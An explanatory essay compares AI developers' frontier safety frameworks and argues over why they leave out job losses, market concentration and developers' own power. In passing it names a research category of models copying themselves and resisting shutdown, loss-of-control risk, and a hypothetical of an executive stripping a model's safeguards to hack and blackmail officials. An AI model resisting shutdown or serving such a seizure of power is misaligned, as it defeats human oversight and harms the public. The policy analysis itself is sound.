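# Why frontier safety frameworks leave out jobs, market concentration and developers' own power

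## What the frameworks cover and what they leave out

A frontier safety framework is a policy that states which dangers an AI developer tests its most advanced ("frontier") models for, and what it will do if a model proves capable of causing them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have one in force. These frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and AI research that moves too fast for anyone to check the results in time.

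Advanced AI could also do harm without any attack or accident. It could take over people's jobs, give a handful of firms control of a technology that everyone else depends on, and make the companies that build it, or the people who run them, very powerful. None of the four companies has set a threshold for job losses or market concentration, and only Anthropic's document touches on the power of developers. The companies may still study these matters, publish about them or lobby on them, but their frameworks don't require them to add a safeguard or hold back a model because of what they find.

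### Origins

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the protections were not ready in time. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt a framework, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

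In the same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and four more joined later. Twelve developers had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them. The most common threats in these policies are biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. A few companies include other threats. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, both list unlawful discrimination, so the format can cover social harms. But METR's list of the threats across all twelve policies has no entry for jobs, market concentration or developers' own power.

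The frameworks' contents now matter beyond the companies. GovAI notes that lawmakers used the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### From a risk to a decision

The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with biological weapons as the example.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes five tests, including that it be severe, measurable and new. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas currently pass: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI also lists five "Research Categories", such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. These are areas where it thinks severe harm is possible but its methods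 are not yet ready, or abilities that matter because they could defeat other safeguards.

For each tracked area, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes how a model's capabilities could lead to a specific harm. In one biological example, a person with basic technical training uses a model's advice to produce a known pathogen and carry out a terrorist attack. OpenAI uses the threat model to set its capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives that novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

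OpenAI then runs automated evaluations before it deploys a model. It tests a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. It sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can call for slower and more expensive evidence, such as probing by experts or laboratory studies. The group bases its verdict on all of this evidence, so a high score does not automatically decide it.

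If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI cannot release it until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. These might be refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring that catches misuse early, or access limited to trusted users. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

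The other companies take roughly the same approach but use different terms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, sets "Critical Capability Levels" and, below them, "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches those levels. A model at a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before an external launch. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts instead from the catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent. Meta identifies scenarios that could produce those outcomes and tests whether a model would contribute substantially to any of them.

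Anthropic has moved furthest from the original design. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current text, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, it may let careless ones take the lead. The company now commits to publishing regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases, and to delaying its most capable models under certain conditions, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It does not promise unconditionally to meet its own industry-wide recommendations. The commitment to stop at the end of the sequence is therefore much firmer in some frameworks than in others.

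Thresholds can also be hard to apply, even where they look numerical. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research counts as crossed if AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings what two years would have brought before. If a normal year multiplied effective scale by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Whether that has happened is another matter:

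- In early November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.
- Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, gave the company's view that this model had not met the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain.
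- A day later Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had determined the threshold to be met, on the strength of expected future models and not of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets the two November documents side by side and points out that both can be true.

A company can also stop even when no threshold requires it to. Anthropic reserved that freedom in its April 2026 revision, according to the change notes (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

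### The risks in the current versions

Companies revise these documents often, so comparisons quickly go out of date. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, gives the current version as 3.4, in effect since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). As of July 2026, the latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* was 3.1, from April. Meta's second version also dates from 2026.

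OpenAI has two documents in force. OpenAI (2026) says that Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, "remains the foundation" of its approach. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The newer document defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident, which is a much lower bar than the older document's.

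In the table, "no" means that the company has set no category or threshold for the risk in that document.

| Risk | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
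| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Named, without tiers of its own | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Under loss of control |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly, through research categories | Yes, mostly exploratory | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes, exploratory | Yes, exploratory | No |
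| Labour displacement | No | No | No | No | No |
| Market concentration | No | No | No | No | No |
| Developers' own power | Touched on | No | No | No | No |

The five documents agree less on the dangers at the top of the table than people often assume. Chemical and biological weapons are the only danger with a full threshold in all five. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattack, though most people would expect one. Harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, appears in two documents, and both companies call their approach to it exploratory. Each company chooses which dangers to cover and revisits that choice every year or so, but all of them have so far chosen to leave out jobs and market concentration.

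### Three different omissions

The last three rows differ enough that an argument for leaving one of them out may not work for the others, so they are better treated separately than as one gap labelled "societal effects".

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or wages because AI does work that people were paid to do. It can happen without any misuse, when an employer buys a model that does the job well and then needs fewer people. It is a structural risk, meaning a harm that arises from the responses of many people and institutions to AI rather than from a single model or user. The better a model works, the more of this harm it may do. This is roughly the opposite of how safeguards against weapons work. A developer can train a model to refuse help with nerve agents with little effect on ordinary customers, but nobody would buy a model that refused to do paid work. Widespread job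 losses could plausibly cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the figure in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, so the size of the harm does not obviously explain why the frameworks leave it out.

Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of the sales, computing power or other inputs in a market. It is also structural, but it describes an industry rather than a model's behavior. A developer can ask its model to plan a cyberattack and score the answer, but it cannot measure its own market share by questioning the model. The harm also arises differently, because prices are high, competitors are weak and customers cannot switch to another supplier.

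Developers' own power is the economic, political or coercive power that an AI company or its leaders gain from controlling advanced models. This risk has an identifiable actor, the company that wrote the framework. A threat model could describe one part of the risk, insider misuse, much as it describes a terrorist with a laboratory. Insider misuse is harmful use of a model by people inside the company that built it. For example, an executive might have the safeguards removed from an internal copy of a model and then use it against rivals or officials. Other parts of the risk fit a threat model less well. A company might become powerful by lawful means, because governments come to rely on it or because its lead in research grows too large for anyone to close.

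Job losses, market concentration and developers' own power can also occur separately. Dozens of competing AI suppliers could put most translators out of work. A single dominant supplier might sell tools that don't affect employment. And a developer with modest sales could hold an unreleased model capable enough to give its leaders an alarming amount of influence.

### What the companies say about everything else

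The exclusion is partial. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions disruption to the global balance of power, and its recommendations to the industry include controls on a company's own chief executive. However, the test for crossing the threshold measures the pace of AI progress, not anybody's power. The other frameworks offer less. Google lists "structural risks" among the things that automated AI research could make worse, but sets no level for them. It judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now against insider misuse of the dangerous capabilities it tracks. OpenAI wants its protections for Critical models to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. These passages treat insiders mainly as a security problem, and a company that grows powerful while everyone in it follows the rules would not trigger any of them.

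Each company also says briefly that it deals with other risks elsewhere. Anthropic writes that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". OpenAI refers to a wider "safety stack" for harms below its severity threshold, and Google refers to its broader "responsibility and safety practices". None of these statements mentions jobs, market concentration or the developer's own position.

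The other measures these frameworks point to may not fill the gaps. A usage policy sets rules for customers. It can forbid them to plan an attack, but it does little to restrict an employer who lawfully replaces half an office, and it does not address the market share of the company that wrote it. Research on societal impacts can measure job losses, but a worrying result does not trigger a procedure, as a worrying biology test does at OpenAI. Google's "other practices" may well do more than the phrase reveals, but readers cannot tell from the framework.

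Meta is the most open about its reasons. It concedes that its framework leaves out some catastrophic harms because they "unfold gradually" or because people could partly repair them. Meta calls these harms serious and assigns them to "other safety and integrity processes". Its reasons are therefore speed and repairability, which are among the criteria Meta and OpenAI use to decide what a framework should contain.

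## How the inclusion criteria screen out job losses and concentrated power

Meta's two reasons come from a list of inclusion criteria, the tests that a risk must pass before a framework covers it. Meta (2025) set out four in the first version of its framework that February. OpenAI followed in April with five, and credited Meta in a footnote with part of the idea. By June the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, had expressed the same thinking in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum's members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

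| Test | Meta | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate | A causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | A credible pathway to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely |
| Measurable | No separate test | Evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm | No separate feature |
| Severe | Devastating, large-scale and potentially irreversible effects | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
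| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor without general-purpose AI | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor without frontier AI | More dangerous than existing tools such as search engines |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it | The same as Meta's | Effects could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

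The Forum is the least strict of the three. It calls its criteria "features" and describes frameworks as "especially valuable" for risks that share them. Meta and OpenAI require a risk to meet every criterion, so a harm costing a trillion dollars could be excluded because it took ten years to arrive.

The companies may still consider an excluded harm important. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the five criteria, presents them as a way to identify the risks the company should prepare for. Meta added its sentence about gradual or partly repairable harms only in the 2026 version of its framework. The sentence gives no examples, so readers must judge for themselves whether it covers job losses.

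### Deaths and dollars

Size is the easiest test to state, and the companies state it very differently. OpenAI sets the highest bar, at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum sets its economic bar roughly ten times lower. It cites as a precedent Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Meta gives no figure, and neither does Anthropic's policy, which uses the broader phrase "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

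Little is known about how the companies chose their thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve frameworks and found no company that documented how it decided how much risk to accept. They quote xAI's much lower threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But xAI counts only damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, so lost wages would not count, however large.

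The definitions also differ in which harms they can count. Job losses convert fairly easily into dollars, but a threshold set in deaths and dollars could miss the loss of free elections altogether, because that loss is hard to put a dollar figure on and need not kill anyone. Anthropic's phrase would probably cover it, as would the definition of a catastrophic incident used by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, which includes disruption that severely affects "government functions". The Forum quotes FEMA's definition, but its own description of severity mentions only harm to people and economic damage.

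### A 2% cut in US wages

US employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. If AI gradually reduced that total, leaving it 2% lower in the third year than it would otherwise have been, workers would lose $260 billion that year (0.02 × $13 trillion). If the loss grew in equal steps, they would lose about $87 billion in the first year and $173 billion in the second, bringing the three-year total to $520 billion.

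The first year's loss would exceed the Forum's threshold of tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's phrase "hundreds of billions" presumably means at least $200 billion, and the running total would pass that before the end of the second year. This holds for any wage bill above $10 trillion, because 2% of it would be more than $200 billion.

Lost wages may not count as "economic damage", however, because the money goes to other people. For example, an insurer might pay a claims processor $80,000 a year, then buy an AI system that does the same work for $20,000. The worker loses $80,000 a year. The insurer saves $60,000, which goes to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower premiums. The other $20,000 goes to the AI supplier, which spends some of it on chips and electricity and keeps the rest. The claims still get processed, and the worker is free to do other work. If the worker finds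 another job, the country as a whole may produce more than it did before.

On this accounting, most of the $260 billion in lost wages is a transfer from workers to owners and customers. The damage is the country's net loss from months people spend out of work instead of producing something, skills that nobody will pay for any more, illness, and towns losing their main source of income. These losses are probably much smaller than the lost wages. They would reach $200 billion in the third year only if more than three quarters of the lost wages were a net loss rather than a transfer.

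So a company could reasonably argue that a 2% cut in wages falls short of OpenAI's bar, but it would have trouble applying that argument to the rest of its framework. One of Meta's catastrophic outcomes is "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" through large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. Money that a scammer takes from a pensioner is also a transfer. The scam is worse than a redundancy because the scammer broke the law and the victim never agreed, but neither fact changes the amount lost. OpenAI leaves "economic damage" undefined. If the term covers what victims lose, lost wages can pass the test, but if it covers only society's net loss, theft and ransom payments need the same discount as wages.

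### Why job losses fail anyway

The other tests give mixed results. Job losses are plausible as the companies use the term, since it takes few causal steps to get from a capable model to a smaller payroll. Meta also wants a scenario it can simulate. It could give a model a month of a claims processor's work and see how much the model completes, but this wouldn't simulate the employer's decision about whether to cut jobs.

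OpenAI's measurability test is harder for job losses to meet. The test requires a score that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. A developer can build an evaluation of office work, but the number of people who lose their jobs also depends on what the model costs, what customers will accept from a machine and how much extra work cheaper labour creates.

Whether the loss is net new depends on how one describes it. The recession of 2008–09 cut US wages by more than 2%, so a fall of that size has happened before. A 2% fall in a growing economy, caused by software taking over office work, might well be new. OpenAI's wording leaves room for this narrower description, since an outcome can be new because of its scale, its cost or who brings it about. OpenAI's biological threshold relies on this, treating a novice's ability to make known pathogens as new even though governments could make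 them long before 2021.

The choice of baseline can also screen out job losses. In 2025 Meta compared its models with "existing tools and resources", which the Frontier Model Forum took to include other companies' frontier models. On that comparison, a model would add almost no new risk if it replaced only slightly more workers than a rival's model. The Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the general problem, in which many models each add too little risk to count as net new, but the total grows. Labour displacement would probably happen this way, one release at a time. Meta's 2026 framework largely avoids the problem because it compares the outcome with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

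Job losses fail the last test most clearly. Losses spread over three years are not instantaneous, and a government can feasibly remedy them by paying unemployment benefit, funding retraining or taxing the companies that gained. Meta and OpenAI consider only whether such measures are feasible, not whether anyone will take them, but feasible measures don't help workers if their government does nothing.

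A more literal reading would include job losses. Both companies ask whether people feel the harm immediately *once the outcome has occurred*, and someone who loses a job does. Meta's added sentence about gradual harms seems to rule out this reading, at least for Meta. OpenAI has no equivalent sentence, but it took its wording almost unchanged from Meta and probably means the same thing.

Even so, Meta does not apply the test evenly. The scams on its list include "pig butchering", in which a criminal builds a false friendship or romance with a victim, often over weeks or months, before taking the money. The total loss grows victim by victim, and banks and courts can sometimes recover part of it, so by ordinary standards the harm is gradual and partly remediable. Each victim's loss may be sudden, but that does not distinguish scams from job losses, since each redundancy is sudden too.

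The criteria leave out job losses for a coherent reason. The harm is slow and repairable enough that other institutions have time to deal with it. This test of speed and repairability is the only one of the five that job losses clearly fail. The reasoning would weaken considerably if displacement came in months instead of years, or on a scale that no government could afford to offset.

### Market concentration

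The criteria exclude market concentration more easily, although a pathway to it exists. The company with the best model could use it to speed up its own research, pull further ahead and leave customers without an alternative. Companies already test the first step by measuring how well their models do AI research. The later steps depend on contracts, chip supplies and rivals' decisions, so evaluating the model would reveal little about them.

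If customers spent $1 trillion a year on AI, and $200 billion of that came from prices above what competition would have allowed, the overcharge would reach OpenAI's bar. But the overcharge, too, is mostly a transfer from customers to the supplier. Society loses the useful things people did not do because AI cost too much, and any better products the missing competitors would have made. The first loss is usually much smaller than the overcharge, and the second is very hard to estimate.

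Monopoly, as ordinarily described, also fails the net new test, because Standard Oil and AT&T both dominated their markets without AI. It fails the test that harm be beyond repair as well, because governments remedied both monopolies, even if slowly. The US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle an antitrust case.

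An AI monopoly might be impossible to break up if the company's systems improved faster than any rival could copy them and the government had come to depend on the company. The main worry would then be the company's power over other people rather than the price of AI.

### An executive with an unreleased model

In a sharper hypothetical case of developers' own power, the chief executive of an AI company controls an unreleased model. A few loyal engineers remove its safeguards. The executive uses it to break into officials' accounts, find material for blackmail, and plan whom to pressure and when. Within months, the executive controls the decisions of a national government.

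The pathway is at least as specific as many in the frameworks, and researchers have described scenarios of this kind in some detail. A company could simulate several of the steps. Meta, for example, already plans to test whether a model can break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering standard alarms. No such test can show whether employees, judges or soldiers would go along with the plot, but Meta accepts similar gaps for the risks it does cover. A terrorist with a perfect recipe would still need materials and a laboratory, for instance, and Meta notes that the path to a catastrophe often involves "numerous external elements" beyond the model.

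The plot looks net new for the same reason as OpenAI's example of the novice. People have seized governments before, but usually needed the cooperation of many others, any of whom could refuse. Someone who could seize one with a model and a handful of engineers would be a new kind of actor, and the cost would be much lower.

The plot may meet the final test, irreversibility, more clearly than most cyberattacks do. A company can restore its systems from backups after a cyberattack, but the executive would try to control the usual remedies for an abuse of political power, which are courts, elections and a free press. Unless someone stopped the plot early, there might be no feasible way to reverse it.

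The remaining criterion is severity. A seizure of a national government would surely count as devastating under Meta's definition. It might not meet OpenAI's, because a takeover could happen without thousands of deaths or any obvious economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be odd to exclude the risk because OpenAI's definition has no measure for it, since nobody has argued that losing control of one's government matters less than losing a large sum of money.

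A company that tests for hacking already covers part of this scenario, since hacking is the most dangerous tool in the plot. But many of the safeguards that follow a worrying test result, such as refusals and vetted access for customers, assume that the threat comes from a user, when here it comes from someone who can have those safeguards switched off.

A company that gains power slowly and lawfully, over ten years of government contracts and indispensable products, does not meet the speed criterion, and its growing influence is hard to detect with a model evaluation. The criteria explain why the frameworks omit this kind of power about as well as they explain the omission of jobs, but they do not explain why the frameworks have no threat model for a sudden seizure of power by insiders. That threat passes all four of Meta's tests on a fair reading, and perhaps four of OpenAI's five.

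### How much judgement the criteria allow

Each of these verdicts requires judgment, and the companies' own decisions suggest that they also use judgment when applying the tests. The clearest example is AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks it because it could bring a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That description seems at odds with the requirement that a tracked risk be measurable.

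OpenAI can measure how much a model speeds up AI research. One way a model can reach the Critical threshold is by letting the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But fast research is not itself a severe harm. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and dangers would appear faster than its staff could find and control them. It does not explain how this would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it more or less admits that nobody can.

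Self-improvement would have fit fairly well among OpenAI's Research Categories, beside the other abilities that could undermine its safeguards. OpenAI gave it full thresholds instead, which was probably sensible. Runaway research could make every other risk on the list harder to manage, and a company can observe it in-house and slow it down. But these are reasons of importance and convenience, and they don't follow from a strict reading of the five criteria.

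Meta took a similar approach to loss of control, which it added in 2026. It tracks the failure of things that prevent harm, such as its ability to evaluate a model before release and monitor it afterwards, rather than listing the harms that could follow, because many of them "may not be reasonably foreseeable". It does not claim to know when those harms would occur, but assumes that catastrophe would "eventually materialize" if control failed. The risk passes the final test because Meta defines loss of control as something that people cannot feasibly undo.

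The same method could work for other risks. A company that cannot predict the harm from a sudden concentration of power could still track whether the safeguards against it are failing. For instance, it could check whether any one person can use the strongest internal model without leaving a record that others can inspect. The method suits job losses less well, because the protections that soften their effects, such as welfare systems and labour laws, lie outside the company.

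Meta, like OpenAI, also keeps a second list for risks that are not ready for thresholds. OpenAI's list includes nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study the danger outside classified settings. Meta's list of emerging risks includes the loss of people's capacity to oversee AI as their own skills decline. Meta writes that this erosion "can be gradual" and links it to growing reliance on AI "throughout society". This is the kind of slow, structural risk that Meta's criteria seem to exclude.

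Neither company's second list mentions jobs, market concentration or insiders who seize power. The criteria decide only which risks get thresholds. They can explain why OpenAI does not hold back a model that might put many people out of work, but not why it has not made job losses a research category, since a risk can become one without passing all five tests.

The criteria also filter only the risks that somebody has proposed. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk before it releases a model.

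### Whether the companies justify their exclusions

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency.

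A score of 0% means a framework has nothing on the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The last column below gives the scores for one criterion, whether a company clearly justifies and documents the risks it leaves out.

| Company | Overall score | Exclusions justified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% |
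| OpenAI | 33% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard. The researchers did deliberately choose a demanding standard, which they describe as aspirational. They scored only what the companies had written, so a score could overstate or understate how careful a company was. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

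Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on exclusions, and five of those scored zero. OpenAI scored highest because it explained some of its choices, such as demoting nuclear risks and handling persuasion elsewhere. Meta had published nearly the same criteria but scored only 10% because it never said which criterion each missing risk had failed. Cohere at least explained that it rejected nuclear risks and autonomous AI because the research on them was too immature.

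These scores are weaker evidence about jobs and power than they may appear. Stelling and colleagues checked the frameworks against a fixed list of risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; automated AI research; and loss of control. Job losses, market concentration and developers' own power are not on it. A company could therefore earn full marks for justifying its exclusions without mentioning any of the three, and Microsoft's 0% doesn't show how Microsoft would defend leaving them out.

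The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, and Meta's first framework. Meta's later sentence about gradual harms might raise its score today, but probably not by much, because the researchers wanted companies to support exclusions with published research, threat models open to inspection or named outside experts. Meta offers none of these for the harms it excludes.

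## The case for a narrow scope

The companies explain their exclusions in a sentence or two, so the fuller defence comes mostly from people who helped design the frameworks or who limited the scope of their own research in similar ways. Holden Karnofsky has written more on the subject than most. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy that came out in February 2026. He is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed that this gives him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He isn't a neutral source, but his arguments don't depend on his neutrality.

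Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls a framework's central promises "if-then commitments" and concedes that they "are not a good fit for all risks from AI". They suit dangers that people can feasibly prevent. Harms that "build up over many relatively smaller incidents" may be too hard to prepare for, and he thinks it may be best to notice them and react. He doesn't mention jobs, but job losses fit this description well because they result from thousands of separate decisions by employers.

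Defenders of a narrow scope can argue that a developer shouldn't even try to prevent these harms because a decision about one model would achieve little, because a company shouldn't set social policy, or because governments already have the right tools. A reader could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

### One model among many

A framework governs decisions about whether to train or release a particular model. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims processors. Developer A has a new model that could do 40% of their work, and a rival, B, already sells one that could do 35%. If A withholds its model, the insurer buys B's. Assuming that jobs fall in proportion to the work, the insurer cuts 350 jobs instead of 400, and the other 50 last only until B's next release closes the gap. If that takes six months, A has preserved 25 person-years of employment (50 × 0.5) and lost the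 contract.

If A is far ahead and B's model could do only 10% of the work, withholding A's model would save 300 jobs for as long as the lead lasted. The argument is therefore weakest for a developer with a long lead, whose decisions matter most.

Withholding a model does even less to reduce market concentration. If the leading developer withholds a model, its customers go to the runner-up, and the market may end up just as concentrated around a different company.

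*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It excludes structural harms, which it defines as those that changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls" would not have prevented. The paper leaves them out because each tends to need its own remedy, often "new norms or institutions" that a developer would struggle to supply. Its examples include growing inequality, the gradual transfer of economic and political responsibilities to AI, and the loss of a sense of achievement as AI does more of people's work. Unemployment also fits the definition, though the paper does not list it.

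Researchers with no frontier model to sell have chosen nearly the same scope as the frontier safety frameworks. In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) describe a database of AI risks for public services in India, beginning with education and lending. They count something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably fix it. Caste discrimination by a lending model counts, because the developer can retrain the model, but labour market disruption doesn't, because nobody can solve it "through technical iteration alone". Yet they also place labour disruption in a category that they say includes some of the most existential threats from AI. They exclude it because of what technical work can fix, which shows that a narrow scope doesn't require a commercial motive. Their choice doesn't settle what a company should weigh before releasing a model, which is a different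 decision from what to put in a database for auditors and system designers.

Another argument for a narrow scope is that society can contain some harms before they grow too large. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes tests for choosing which capabilities deserve an if-then commitment. He looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after countermeasures. He says fraud might fall short because, even if a model were very good at scams, the first wave would push banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses grew too large. (Meta does cover scams.) His six capabilities concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and automated AI research. Job losses aren't among them, and a defender could say that they resemble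 fraud, because the first layoffs would show up in the unemployment figures and give governments time to act.

Karnofsky also wants safeguards to prevent more harm than they cause, counting the benefits people lose while a model's release is delayed. Refusing to help with nerve agents easily passes that test, but withholding a model that does paid work may not, because it protects a claims processor's wage by denying an insurer's owners and customers the savings from using the model.

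### The same problem with weapons

Much of this reasoning also applies to the risks that the frameworks do cover. If one model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist can turn to a less guarded rival, just as the insurer can. Anthropic rewrote its policy largely because of this problem. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that a company pausing alone in today's political climate would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably help its competitors raise money and recruit. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he similarly argues that many of the people building AI don't want to slow down at all, so little would change if the cautious ones withdrew.

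Anthropic still kept weapons in its policy, and it made recommendations to the industry where it could not promise to act alone. It could have done the same for job losses by stating what developers and governments should do at a given level of capability, while admitting that one company can't do it alone.

Defenders of a narrow scope can reply that a developer can reduce the risk from weapons without stopping development. Anthropic built classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It reports that it did this alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. An inexpensive safeguard can spread through an industry even when a pause cannot. Nobody has an equivalent safeguard for jobs, because no filter could let a model do useful work while blocking the work that people are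 paid for.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants developers to withhold models to save jobs, but a weaker one if the threshold would trigger something milder, such as a private warning to labour ministries three months before release. Defenders of a narrow scope can answer with another of Karnofsky's tests, which reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are hard to put in place. If a measure is quick and cheap, a company should take it now rather than wait for a model to reach a threshold. By that logic, developers should already be giving such warnings, even without a threshold that requires them.

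### What a safety case would have to show

Google requires a safety case for its most dangerous models, and trying to write one for jobs makes the difficulty clearer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case concerns one system in a particular setting, while a framework applies to everything a company builds at the frontier.

An example safety case covers a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the system lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event. The evidence comes from capability tests, outside experts who try to break the system, and forecasts of how much users might improve it after release. The case must also state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument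 holds.

If the developer instead had to show a less than 1% chance that the system would put a million people out of work within a year, the argument from inability would still work while models are weak. A model that can't get through a month of claims processing can't replace a claims processor. Once a model can do that work, the developer would have to argue that employers will move people to other tasks, or that cheaper services will create enough new demand to keep them busy. Employers and statistical agencies hold the evidence for those claims, and it changes with interest rates and rivals' prices. The developer would also have to separate the jobs lost to its own model from those lost to other developers' models.

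Buhl and colleagues add that reviewers should presume a system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Under that presumption, almost any model good at office work would fail, because nobody could show that it would not harm employment, even if it never did. A company would then have to stop selling useful models or accept arguments that nobody believed.

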